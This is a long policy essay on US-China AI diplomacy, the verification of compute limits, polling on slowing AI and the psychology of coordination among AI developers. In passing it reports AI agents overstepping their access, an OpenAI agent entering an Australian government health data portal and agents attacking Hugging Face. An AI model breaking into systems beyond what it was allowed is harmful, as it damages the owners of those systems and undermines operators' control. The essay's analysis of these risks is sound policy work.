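| Channel for incidents | Yes, in September | Direct alerts about serious incidents | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military decisions | No | Humans always take part | AI stays under human control |
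| Guardrails | No | "Joint guardrails", not yet defined | Greater cooperation on AI |

*Compiled from the governments' September summaries and press reports of the November talks.*

Immediately after the meeting, China but not the United States had published an official account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The following week, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. The best evidence for it is therefore one American official's television interview.

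Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding would rule out very little. Nobody has said which military actions count as major, and an officer who approves a computer's list of targets without reading it is, in a sense, involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent* that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The understanding is loose enough that these plans don't necessarily conflict with it. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

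### A hotline with nobody on it yet

The incident channel is more promising, because both governments have agreed to it in writing and it requires them only to share information. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and probably employ technical staff to do it.

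Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. This is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal. If an agent built in California did the same in China, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an American attack. A quick message could prevent that misunderstanding if the officials believed it.

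The dialogue was supposed to meet by November. The Korea Times, in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), took this to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, and press accounts of that week don't mention a separate session of AI officials. By contrast, the two countries' new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

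### "The Chinese won't pause"

In September, Bessent gave the administration's main reason for not slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. Trump makes the same point: "whoever wins SI wins".

One of these claims is about the prize. If the loser really gets nothing, racing is far more attractive, as it is in Tan's model. The other is about what China would do. It is a fair argument against stopping alone, but not against a joint pause that the United States could leave as soon as China broke it. Bessent's claim would be easier to judge if Washington had offered Beijing such a deal and Beijing had refused.

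He and Trump also say the United States is well ahead. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If so, the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, since a few months' delay is dangerous mainly if the race is close.

Frudd reports that Trump is open to "moderate regulations", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He can consistently want guardrails with Xi while rejecting a global regulator, but someone would still need to verify a bilateral agreement.

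His account of what China wants has changed. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Al Bayan reports that after the talks he said China wanted to stop America's progress because America was so far ahead. He may have learned something in between. But if he hears every proposal for restraint as an attempt to catch up, Xi will find it hard to convince him that one is sincere.

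Beijing publicly calls for human control of AI and objects mainly to who writes the rules. It hasn't said that it would refuse to pause. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, China opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' development of AI. After the September summit, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should have a central role in building a fairer system (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). This position is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan, in which developers in democracies settle on standards before their governments approach China, because Beijing would be joining a framework drafted without it.

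China also has reason to suspect that a pause would keep it in second place. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position gains little from pausing unless the agreement also gives it something, such as chips or a share of the benefits.

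The chip controls may still help restrain AI if they slow China's developers and so make Washington less afraid to slow American ones. But Bessent presents the controls as a way to stay ahead, and nobody has offered to relax them in return for Chinese restraint.

### What inspectors would have to find

If the two governments agreed on a limit, they would have to verify how many advanced chips each country has, what those chips are used for, and which models developers have built but not released. Each of these is harder to verify than the one before.

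Chips are the easiest to check, because few companies make them and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. How easy they are to check depends on the size of the training run the agreement forbids. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 calculations a second, though developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice.

| Largest training run allowed (calculations) | H100 chips needed to exceed it in 90 days | Electricity they use |
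|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

*Approximate figures, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.*

A secret site that draws 45 megawatts needs a large building, cooling equipment and a high-capacity grid connection, which satellites or spies might notice. A site that draws 0.45 megawatts could fit in an ordinary office block. The limit also has to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If they cut the requirement by two thirds a year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today will take about 3,600 in two years.

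In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check what declared chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and developers would keep records of how they trained that model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare their snapshots with the records.

Random sampling is good at detecting large violations but not small ones. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, they have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If the run uses only 320 chips, the chance falls to 3 per cent, and inspectors would have to check about 9,400 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. Sampling declared chips would never reveal undeclared ones, so Shavit also proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards.

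In a later paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent methods of verification. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They concluded that engineers had yet to build or stress-test most of the technology. Nvidia has since developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in. This would help against smuggling but wouldn't reveal what the chip was doing.

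Internal models are the hardest to verify. A finished model fits on a few hard drives, so no inspection can prove that a government hasn't kept a copy. A developer can also improve a model without a huge new training run, or use it to design its successor on the same chips that serve customers. The best method so far is to put people inside the company, as Anthropic has done with METR. But METR is an American organisation that Anthropic invited in. An American inspector in a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese inspector in an American one, could learn enough to help a rival catch up.

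Proposals to pace AI face a verification problem. The methods closest to working would detect large training runs, but Amodei worries most about AI speeding up its own development, which happens inside companies. With present methods, the United States and China could probably verify a high limit on those runs, at least at declared sites, but they couldn't yet verify a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one.

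### "As long as you and I are in charge"

At the start of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge of things", they would "never have a problem". He was being polite to his host, but his words literally mean that relations depend on the two leaders rather than on rules.

There is some evidence that coordination depends partly on individual leaders. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump is "Xi's best option", because other parts of his administration are behind the latest chip controls. Trump also moved from leaving AI "exactly where it is" to "joint guardrails" in eight weeks, though no new law or treaty required him to. A different president might have refused to discuss the subject.

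But Trump and Xi were both in power when their countries fought a trade war in 2025, and when Trump's Commerce Department tightened the chip controls three days before the summit. The speed of Trump's change of mind is another reason not to rely on it, since he could reverse it as quickly. KJZZ reports that he was under pressure from growing technology outages in the United States and had just replaced his cyber director. That suggests his position on guardrails depends on events as well as on his friendship with Xi.

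So far, the two countries' rivalry has more institutional support than their cooperation does. Trump has two years left in office. The next president would not be obliged to honour the military understanding, and could not tell from it exactly what Trump had agreed. The dialogue could lapse as the Geneva talks did. The controls on AI chips have lasted better. They began under Biden in 2022, and although Trump has loosened some and tightened others, they stay in force until somebody changes them. A new Congress takes its seats in January, and Democrats are promising to push for stricter controls.

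Even a modest agreement can outlast the people who made it. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and specified the equipment, the routes and who would maintain them. Within 16 months President Kennedy was dead and Nikita Khrushchev had lost power, but their successors used the line during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. But a working line doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

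Trump and Xi's next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But on 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some way, as myportal.gr's *Τραμπ* (2026) reports.

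## Surveys: what people want, what they think others want, and what groups do

Trump has mostly resisted slowing AI down, but in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

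### How firmly Americans want a slowdown

More than one poll supports this result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63 per cent of adults said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19 per cent "at about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly", while 16 per cent were not sure. An Ipsos poll in March, listed in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), found that 66 per cent agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

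The poll figures hardly changed between February and the autumn, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in between. But the answers in the later poll add up to 99 per cent, so almost no one was recorded as unsure. If we leave unsure people out of Pew's figures too, 75 per cent of the rest said "too quickly", so worry about the pace may have fallen. We can't tell from these two polls whether it did, or whether unsure people say "about right" when a pollster presses them.

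None of these questions mentioned a trade-off. In the experiments on generosity, people's stated character predicted their behaviour less well with real money than with imaginary money, and answering a poll is closer to the imaginary case. Some pollsters do mention a trade-off, usually losing ground to China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a survey of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, but voters who wanted both caution and a lead over China had to choose one.

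When pollsters don't force that choice, many people seem to want both. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. A majority supported stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 2026. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the prevailing view was that it should slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The AI Policy Institute campaigns on the issue, and its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of the 1,007 likely voters it surveyed favoured safety measures over either a ban or unrestricted development.

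Americans agree less about who should be in charge. Fox News found voters split between the technology industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent), with 11 per cent for the president. But the question allowed only one choice, and people may accept a regulator that wasn't their first. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries rated different ways of regulating AI from 1 to 7, and even the less popular designs scored above the midpoint.

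AI researchers may be less cautious than the public on at least one question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers and members of the American public whether they would support an advanced AI project if they believed the AI had experiences of its own. In the control version, 42 per cent of the public supported the project, but only 21 per cent did when it had no safeguards. AI researchers were on average 0.29 points more supportive than the public on a five-point scale. They may answer differently if asked about slowing AI down, which this question did not cover.

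The July statement by employees of frontier developers isn't a survey either, because the number of signatures doesn't show what share of the staff agree. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen it.

### Guessing what everyone else thinks

People can also be wrong about what others want. Psychologists call a shared mistake of this kind pluralistic ignorance. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) credits the social psychologist Floyd Allport with introducing the concept about a century ago. Researchers have measured it most thoroughly for climate change. They ask people whether they support something and what percentage of others they think support it, then compare the answers.

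The largest such study, by Peter Andre and colleagues (2024), drew on interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for the Global Climate Change Survey. Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024) reports that 69 per cent said they would give at least 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change. On average, respondents thought only 43 per cent of people in their country would say the same, and they underestimated their compatriots' willingness in every country. Saying one would give money is easier than giving it, so the low guesses may be closer to what people would really do.

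Surveys about policies avoid part of that problem, because support for a policy is itself an opinion. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans to estimate national support for four climate policies. They compared the estimates with polls that described the policies in the same words. Depending on the policy, 66 to 80 per cent of Americans supported it, but the average estimate was between 37 and 43 per cent. Both Democrats and Republicans underestimated support.

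In Germany, by contrast, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues surveyed 2,801 people around the 2021 election and found no general tendency to underestimate support (*Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*).

| What people estimated | Where | Actual share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to give 1% of income | 125 countries | 69% | 43% |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | United States | 80% | 43% |
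| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies | United States | 67% | 37% |
| Support a tax on aviation fuel | Germany | 60% | 53% |
| Support a carbon tax on all goods and services | Germany | 41% | 47% |
| Support banning new petrol and diesel cars by 2030 | Germany | 28% | 33% |

*From Our World in Data, Sparkman and colleagues and Barnfield and colleagues. The German estimates are medians and the others are averages.*

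People who aren't sure tend to guess towards the middle, so they guess too low when support is high and too high when it is low. That would account for the three German results in the table, but not the American ones, because moving from 67 per cent towards 50 can't produce a guess of 37. Most Americans really do seem to believe that only a minority holds the majority view.

People who work in politics can misjudge public opinion too. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) draws on six surveys from 2014 to 2016, including one of about a hundred congressional staff. The staff underestimated public support for regulating carbon dioxide, whether or not they favoured it themselves. Their guesses also leaned towards their own opinions, as the public's did.

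The same surveys covered what Americans and Chinese people believed about each other. After the two governments announced a climate agreement in 2014, 64 per cent of Americans expected the United States to keep its commitments and 47 per cent expected China to. Scholars of international relations were more pessimistic about both countries, at 48 and 37 per cent. In a separate, unrepresentative sample, Americans guessed that a smaller share of Chinese people than of Americans believed global warming was happening. The actual figure for China was 98 per cent, though that survey had no "don't know" option.

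Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for AI, so we know that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but not whether they know that most others agree. Sparkman and colleagues note that perceptions often lag when opinion has changed but policy has not, which could well be true of AI. Knowing what developers think their rivals would accept, and what American and Chinese officials believe about each other, would be even more useful, but a public poll can't measure either. The climate results are only a reason to suspect that these guesses are wrong.

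### What the true figures change

If people hold back because they misjudge each other, telling them the truth should help. Mildenberger and Tingley tested this by telling a random group of Americans, in a single sentence, that 98 per cent of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. Their support for the agreement with China rose slightly, by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Part of the effect seems to have come from people raising their estimate of how many Chinese people expected China to keep its promises. Mildenberger and Tingley attribute nearly 40 per cent of the effect to this change, but the figures they print, 0.09 out of 0.35, come to about a quarter, perhaps because the two calculations used different controls. Both shares are uncertain, because something else about a person could affect both their view of China and their support for the agreement.

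Barnfield and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They showed half their German sample a page of poll results, such as 73 per cent support for taxing aviation fuel. When they questioned everyone again two weeks later, people who had seen the page estimated public support for the survey's four proposals to be 2 or 3 percentage points higher than the others did. For a carbon tax, the gain was about 8 points among the third who had started with the lowest estimates.

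Their own attitudes and plans did not change significantly. They briefly thought parliament was more likely to pass some of the policies, but this effect had disappeared by the second survey. Germans had little misperception to correct, so the experiment doesn't show that correction would fail in the United States. The question wording was also a problem. The page gave 73 per cent support for the aviation tax, from a poll asking whether it was a good idea, but only 60 per cent of the researchers' own sample agreed that the government should impose it. A guess of 60 per cent would therefore have matched the sample but been too low compared with the poll.

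A newer paper, *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026), suggests another reason why correction may disappoint. It reports on surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States, who often underestimated others' support for climate action but overestimated how much others were doing about it. Correcting both beliefs would then be partly discouraging, because people would learn that others do less than they thought.

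AI developers are in a similar position. Several of their leaders have said publicly that they want a slower pace, so their rivals can know this without a survey. But the rivals can't easily tell whether any developer has slowed down.

### Ten firms that all want to slow down

Suppose ten firms are developing AI, and each would most like all ten to slow down. But none wants to be left behind, so each is a conditional cooperator that slows down only if at least eight of the other nine do.

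| Firms that have slowed | Other slow firms, as a slow firm sees it | Slow firms, as a racing firm sees it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | – | All stay slow |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | The last firm slows too |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | Depends on who moves first |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | The slow firms go back to racing |
| 0 | – | 0 | All keep racing |

Whether all ten firms are slowing or all ten are racing, each sees the other nine doing the same and has no reason to change. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the firms want the same things in each.

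The composition error is inferring what a group will do from what its members want, or the reverse. The ten firms are racing, though a poll of them would find unanimous support for slowing down. Someone who sees them racing may wrongly conclude that they want to race, and someone who polls them may wrongly predict that they will slow down.

The outcome can also depend on very few firms. Suppose each of ten firms will hold back only if at least eight others do. If one firm insists on racing, the other nine can still hold back, because each sees eight others doing so. If two insist, the remaining eight each see at most seven others holding back, so they all race. A survey would correctly find that 80 per cent of the industry was willing to slow down, even though no firm was doing so.

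In practice each firm has to guess what the others will do. Suppose one of ten firms thinks that each of its nine rivals has an 80 per cent chance of slowing down, independently of the rest. The chance that at least eight of them will slow down is 44 per cent. If the firm raises its estimate for each rival to 83 per cent, that chance rises to 53 per cent. A firm that slows down only when the chance is above 50 per cent would then switch from racing to slowing down. If all ten firms followed this rule and revised their estimates in the same way, all ten would slow down.

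That 3-point revision is about as large as the lasting effect of the German poll results. But if the firms had started at 37 per cent, the average American guess about support for a carbon tax, 3 more points would have raised the chance only from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. Correcting beliefs can therefore do a lot, but only when firms already come close to trusting each other. A binding agreement that took effect only once nine firms had signed would work whether or not they do, as with the refund for players asked to fund a sanctioning system.

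### Why a majority can go without

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to get what all their members want. Suppose 170 million Americans would each gain $1,000 from a slower AI race, and one of them could raise the chance of a slowdown by one in a million by campaigning for a day, at a cost of $200. That day is worth $170,000 to the whole group but only a tenth of a cent to the person campaigning, who therefore has good reason not to do it.

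A company that would lose $10 billion from a slowdown gains $100 million on average by lowering the chance of one by a single percentage point, so it can afford a lot of lobbyists. A small group with a lot at stake may therefore defeat a much larger one, even if the larger group would gain more in total.

Olson thought that large groups could overcome this through compulsion, as with taxes, or by giving members something that non-members don't get. Voting also helps, because it takes much less time and effort than a day of campaigning. But voters need to know whom to vote for, and the AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either main party had an advantage in handling AI. Olson was more hopeful about small groups, in which each member gets a larger share of the benefit, so his argument gives less reason to expect failure among a handful of developers than among millions of voters.

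A small group can also settle into behavior that many of its members would rather change. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed ice hockey players who went without helmets because the other players did, although many would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Judging only by what they wore, a spectator would have thought they didn't mind head injuries. Schelling's broader point was that people respond to what others are doing, which can produce a result that none of them would have chosen.

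Neither argument proves that AI developers want to slow down. Firms eager to race would act the same way, and they might find it useful to sound reluctant.

### "China" and "the labs"

The composition error is easy to make when a group has a name. Even "the American public" can hold a set of views that no sensible American holds. Imagine three equal groups of voters:

| Voters | AI should slow down | The US must stay ahead of China | Slowing down would lose the lead |
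|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another third | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rest | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each voter's views are consistent, but a majority wants to slow down, a majority wants to stay ahead and a majority thinks doing both is impossible. This could explain the CBS News result. Many individuals may instead contradict themselves, or want both countries to slow down with the United States still in front. We can't tell which from the overall percentages. A politician who says the public is confused, or that it has chosen to race, is treating a set of totals as one person's opinion.

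It makes less sense to treat "the labs" as a single agent, because nobody decides for all of them. When somebody says the labs want to race or to be regulated, it helps to ask which labs they mean and what each would do if the others went first. Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for a slower pace, but no common limit followed. The example of the ten firms shows that this could happen even if all three were sincere.

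China is more like a single agent, because its leaders can order a Chinese company to stop, whereas OpenAI can't order Anthropic to do anything. Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" could therefore be a reasonable prediction of what China's leaders will decide. But the speed at which Chinese companies are developing AI is poor evidence for it, because without an order to stop, they may just be racing each other or the Americans.

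Chinese officials have the same difficulty reading the United States. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, Anthropic has delayed a model, Trump wants guardrails but not a brake, and his Commerce Department has tightened the chip controls. An official in Beijing could pick any of these and call it what America wants. To predict what the United States will do, the official would do better to find out who can make the decision and what that person expects China to do in return.

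## How people explain failures to cooperate

To judge whether a rival will hold back, an official first has to explain why it hasn't already. The usual advice, given in Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024), is to deter a greedy state but be more careful with an insecure one, because threats may frighten it into arming further. The same choice arises with a developer that races. Psychologists have found that people often misjudge the reasons for each other's conduct, though not always in the same direction.

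### The assigned essay

In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's true opinion of him on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly in favour). Students who believed the writers had chosen their own side put the pro-Castro writer at about 60 and the anti-Castro writer at about 17. Other students learned that an instructor had assigned the side, which made the essay very poor evidence of the writer's opinion. They still put the two writers at about 44 and 23, so the gap only halved when it should have mostly closed.

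In 1977, Lee Ross gave the name "fundamental attribution error" to the tendency to underestimate how much the situation controls behaviour and overestimate how much a person's character does. Someone who sees a developer racing and decides that its leaders are reckless may be making this error if almost anyone in their position would race.

People in some countries seem less prone than others to explain behaviour by personality rather than circumstances. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) reviews the research for American military readers. In one study, American newspapers explained murders mostly by the killer's personality, while Chinese newspapers paid more attention to circumstances. In another, Koreans predicted whether someone would help from the person's past behaviour and the present situation, but Americans largely ignored the situation. The contrast may be smaller than these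 studies suggest, since a comparison of Americans and Chinese on 12 mental tasks found very few differences.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

Leaders often have only reputation to go on when they judge one another. *The name of the game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) tested how well reputation predicts cooperation. Dormitory assistants at Stanford named students they thought especially likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and others especially likely to defect. Forty-eight of these students, all men, then played the game for seven rounds. The experimenters called it the Wall Street Game for half of them and the Community Game for the other half, and changed nothing else. They repeated the experiment in Hebrew with Israeli fighter pilots, whose instructors made the predictions.

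About two thirds of the Stanford players cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one third in the Wall Street Game. The gap was similar among the pilots. Cooperation declined in later rounds under both names but stayed higher in the Community Game. Even predictors who had to consider both names expected a difference of only 15 to 20 percentage points. Their opinions of the individual players didn't predict who cooperated.

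The result about the name is stronger than the result about reputation. With 24 people in each group, an experiment would miss a difference as large as the one between prosocial people and others in games for real money more than half the time. The assistants may also have been poor judges of character. The experiment therefore shows that acquaintances were much too confident in their ability to judge character, but not that character is irrelevant.

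The name probably changed what players expected of each other or what they thought was appropriate. It was also not an institution in the sense used so far, because both games had the same payoffs. Calling AI development a race could have a similar effect on the people involved. But heads of AI companies have known each other for years and have billions of dollars at stake, so a name should influence them less than it influences students who have little other information.

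### How selfish does everyone else seem?

Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998) found a different mistake, which is that people overestimate how much self-interest influences others. They asked students whether they would give blood, either for nothing or for $15, and how many of their fellow students would. The students guessed that the payment would roughly double the share of willing donors, but in their own answers it raised the share by only about 10 percentage points, from a little over 60 per cent. People also overestimated how much others' opinions on public policies depended on personal gain.

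The students only stated their intentions, so they may have understood each other better than it appears from the figures. If the finding is right, though, it complicates the attribution error. A payment is part of the situation, and here people overestimated its effect because they assumed that others were selfish enough to respond to it.

That assumption could stop developers from cooperating. In the stag hunt with risks of 30 and 40 per cent, a developer should be careful if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will be. Suppose the real chance that the rival will be careful is 75 per cent, but the developer puts it at 55 because it thinks everyone in the industry is out for money. The developer will race, and the rival will take this as proof that the developer was greedy all along. Companies may well be more self-interested than blood donors, since their investors expect it,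 but they can still overestimate each other's greed.

### What survived Malle's review

Psychologists used to believe that people explain their own behaviour by their situation and other people's behaviour by their character. Bertram Malle tested this in 2006 by pooling 173 published studies. The average effect size was between −0.02 and 0.10, which is close to zero.

The average combines two opposite patterns. People tended to explain their own part in bad events by the situation and other people's part by their character. They took the credit for good events themselves. Failing to cooperate is a bad event, so the part of the old theory about bad events still applies to an AI race. We should expect a chief executive to explain racing by competition and a critic to explain it by the executive's ambition, whatever the true cause.

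Malle's review doesn't overturn Jones and Harris's result either, because they studied only how observers judge a writer, not how writers judge themselves. Other researchers have repeated the finding many times. Psychologists still argue about whether to call it an error. Abbe points out that in a rich, individualistic country people often do act as they choose, so their behaviour can be good evidence of what they want.

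### What a rival's speed tells you

Robert Jervis applied similar ideas to states. During a 1967 truce in the Vietnam War, American officials took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as a sign of continued aggression. Meanwhile, the United States was sending in more of its own troops and supplies, and the officials didn't seem to notice that Hanoi could draw the same conclusion from American actions.

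Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China wants to use AI to dominate other countries and a 70 per cent chance that it is only afraid of falling behind. China then speeds up its AI programme. A country seeking dominance would do this, say, 90 per cent of the time, and a frightened one 80 per cent. The official should therefore raise the estimate only slightly, from 30 to 33 per cent. But an official who forgets that fear also makes countries speed up, and thinks a frightened country would do so only 10 per cent of the time, will raise it to 79 per cent.

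Clary (2009), in *Altered Perceptions*, argues that attribution errors affected the course of several crises between the United States and China, including the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Such claims are hard to test with history alone because nobody can rerun a crisis with better-informed officials, so some researchers have turned to survey experiments.

### Americans and Chinese in each other's shoes

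In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) questioned members of the public in the United States and China about imaginary confrontations in the South China Sea and near Hawaii. Respondents in both countries thought their own country was acting defensively and the other offensively. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions much more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

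The researchers asked some respondents to think first about how the other country saw things. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate, because they tended to read the step as weakness. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), an unreviewed paper, uses replication data from surveys and experiments in both countries and reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. The overall effect therefore depends partly on how researchers analyse the answers.

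The data are from 2016, and American opinion has changed since then. Abbe reports that the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024. The share with a favourable view of China rose from 14 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2026, but 71 per cent still had an unfavourable view. Americans asked to take China's perspective today might therefore respond more like the Chinese respondents did.

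Other attempts to reduce these suspicions haven't done much better. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran matching experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to consider reasons to feel safer, such as trade between the countries or the difference between offensive and defensive weapons. They also reminded people that each side's fear increases the other's. None of this easily reduced the sense of threat.

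One reason may be that people who try to see another point of view often get it wrong. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, studied 839 Americans. Half described why they felt threatened by climate change or illegal immigration, and the other half tried to guess those reasons. Guessers who also thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance, but the rest did not, even though they seemed to be trying. Officials who think AI is fairly safe may have the same trouble understanding a developer who says it is frightened, and may conclude that the developer has another motive. David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" could be an example, although it could also be correct.

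Perspective-taking sometimes helps. Abbe also describes a simulated arms race in Canada, in which pairs of negotiators who were both good at seeing the other's point of view reached more peaceful outcomes and gained more in total. Pairs who were high in empathy, meaning that they shared the other's feelings, did worse. The negotiators met face to face and could correct a wrong guess, unlike people filling in a survey. This is a modest argument for regular talks between American and Chinese officials, even if the talks produce no agreement.

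Ordinary people don't decide whether to slow down AI, but the leaders who do may not be very different from them. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences. Discussing a decision in a group doesn't reliably reduce the biases that favour conflict. In three large experiments by Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), groups were as prone to these biases as individuals.

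Suspicion can also come from the position a person holds. In the experiments in *The Damocles Delusion*, people assigned to lead a powerful state saw more threat from others than people assigned to lead a weaker one. The leading AI company or country may therefore fear its rivals more than its lead justifies, and a new leader could develop the same fear.

### Grace's question to four men

The opposite mistake is to blame the situation too much, and so excuse people who could have acted differently. Grace (2026) suspects that this is happening with AI. In *An easy coordination problem?*, posted in April before the summer's accidents, she points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI could be a huge danger to humanity, and all keep building it because of the race. She asks, "what exactly is the difficulty?"

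She asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four decided on it together, and whether they couldn't win over the other people they need or work out how to check on each other. On China, she asks whether anyone has found out what Xi Jinping would want in return, or whether everybody just assumes he is beyond reason. The four are rich, powerful and clever, and one has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She doesn't think they are trying as hard as they could.

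Grace asks questions rather than arguing that a pause would be easy, and there are good answers to several of them.

Other firms could carry on during a pause, which would limit how long it could last but wouldn't make it useless. If the best outsider is six months behind and keeps up its pace, the four firms have about six months before it catches up, or longer if outsiders depend on copying their models.

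Investors could object to a delay. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis run companies that others largely own or finance, so they might lose their power if they stopped delivering progress. Musk owns more of his company but still needs other people's capital. However, Anthropic disclosed its training delay to prospective shareholders and still went ahead with its plans to list. Investors might well accept a delay of months more easily if every company delayed at once than if only one did.

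The subscribers' lawsuit showed that antitrust law is a real obstacle to a private agreement, and the four didn't create that obstacle. But they can lawfully ask Congress for a rule that binds them all.

Coordinating with China is harder because chief executives can't negotiate for the United States or offer Xi chips or relief from export controls. But they do influence how Washington sees China. Amodei may be right that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but saying so makes it harder for Beijing to believe that a pause isn't meant to keep China behind.

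Verification is partly a technical problem, but the people who run a company largely decide how much outside evaluators can see inside it.

Some replies to Grace concern the four men themselves. Each may think his own company is the safest and so feel obliged to stay ahead, as in Tan's "saviour premium". They may distrust each other for good reason. Musk helped to found OpenAI, fell out with Altman and later sued him. Or one of them may want to win. Suppose two companies can either share the future equally and safely, or race, with each having a 49 per cent chance of taking everything and a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A leader who values the whole at exactly twice the half should share, but even a slight preference for total victory, such as valuing the whole at 2.05 times the half, makes racing the better choice. If a disaster is as bad as losing ten half-shares,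 he should race only if he values the whole at more than about 2.45 times the half.

| Obstacle | What others impose on the leaders | What the leaders add |
|---|---|---|
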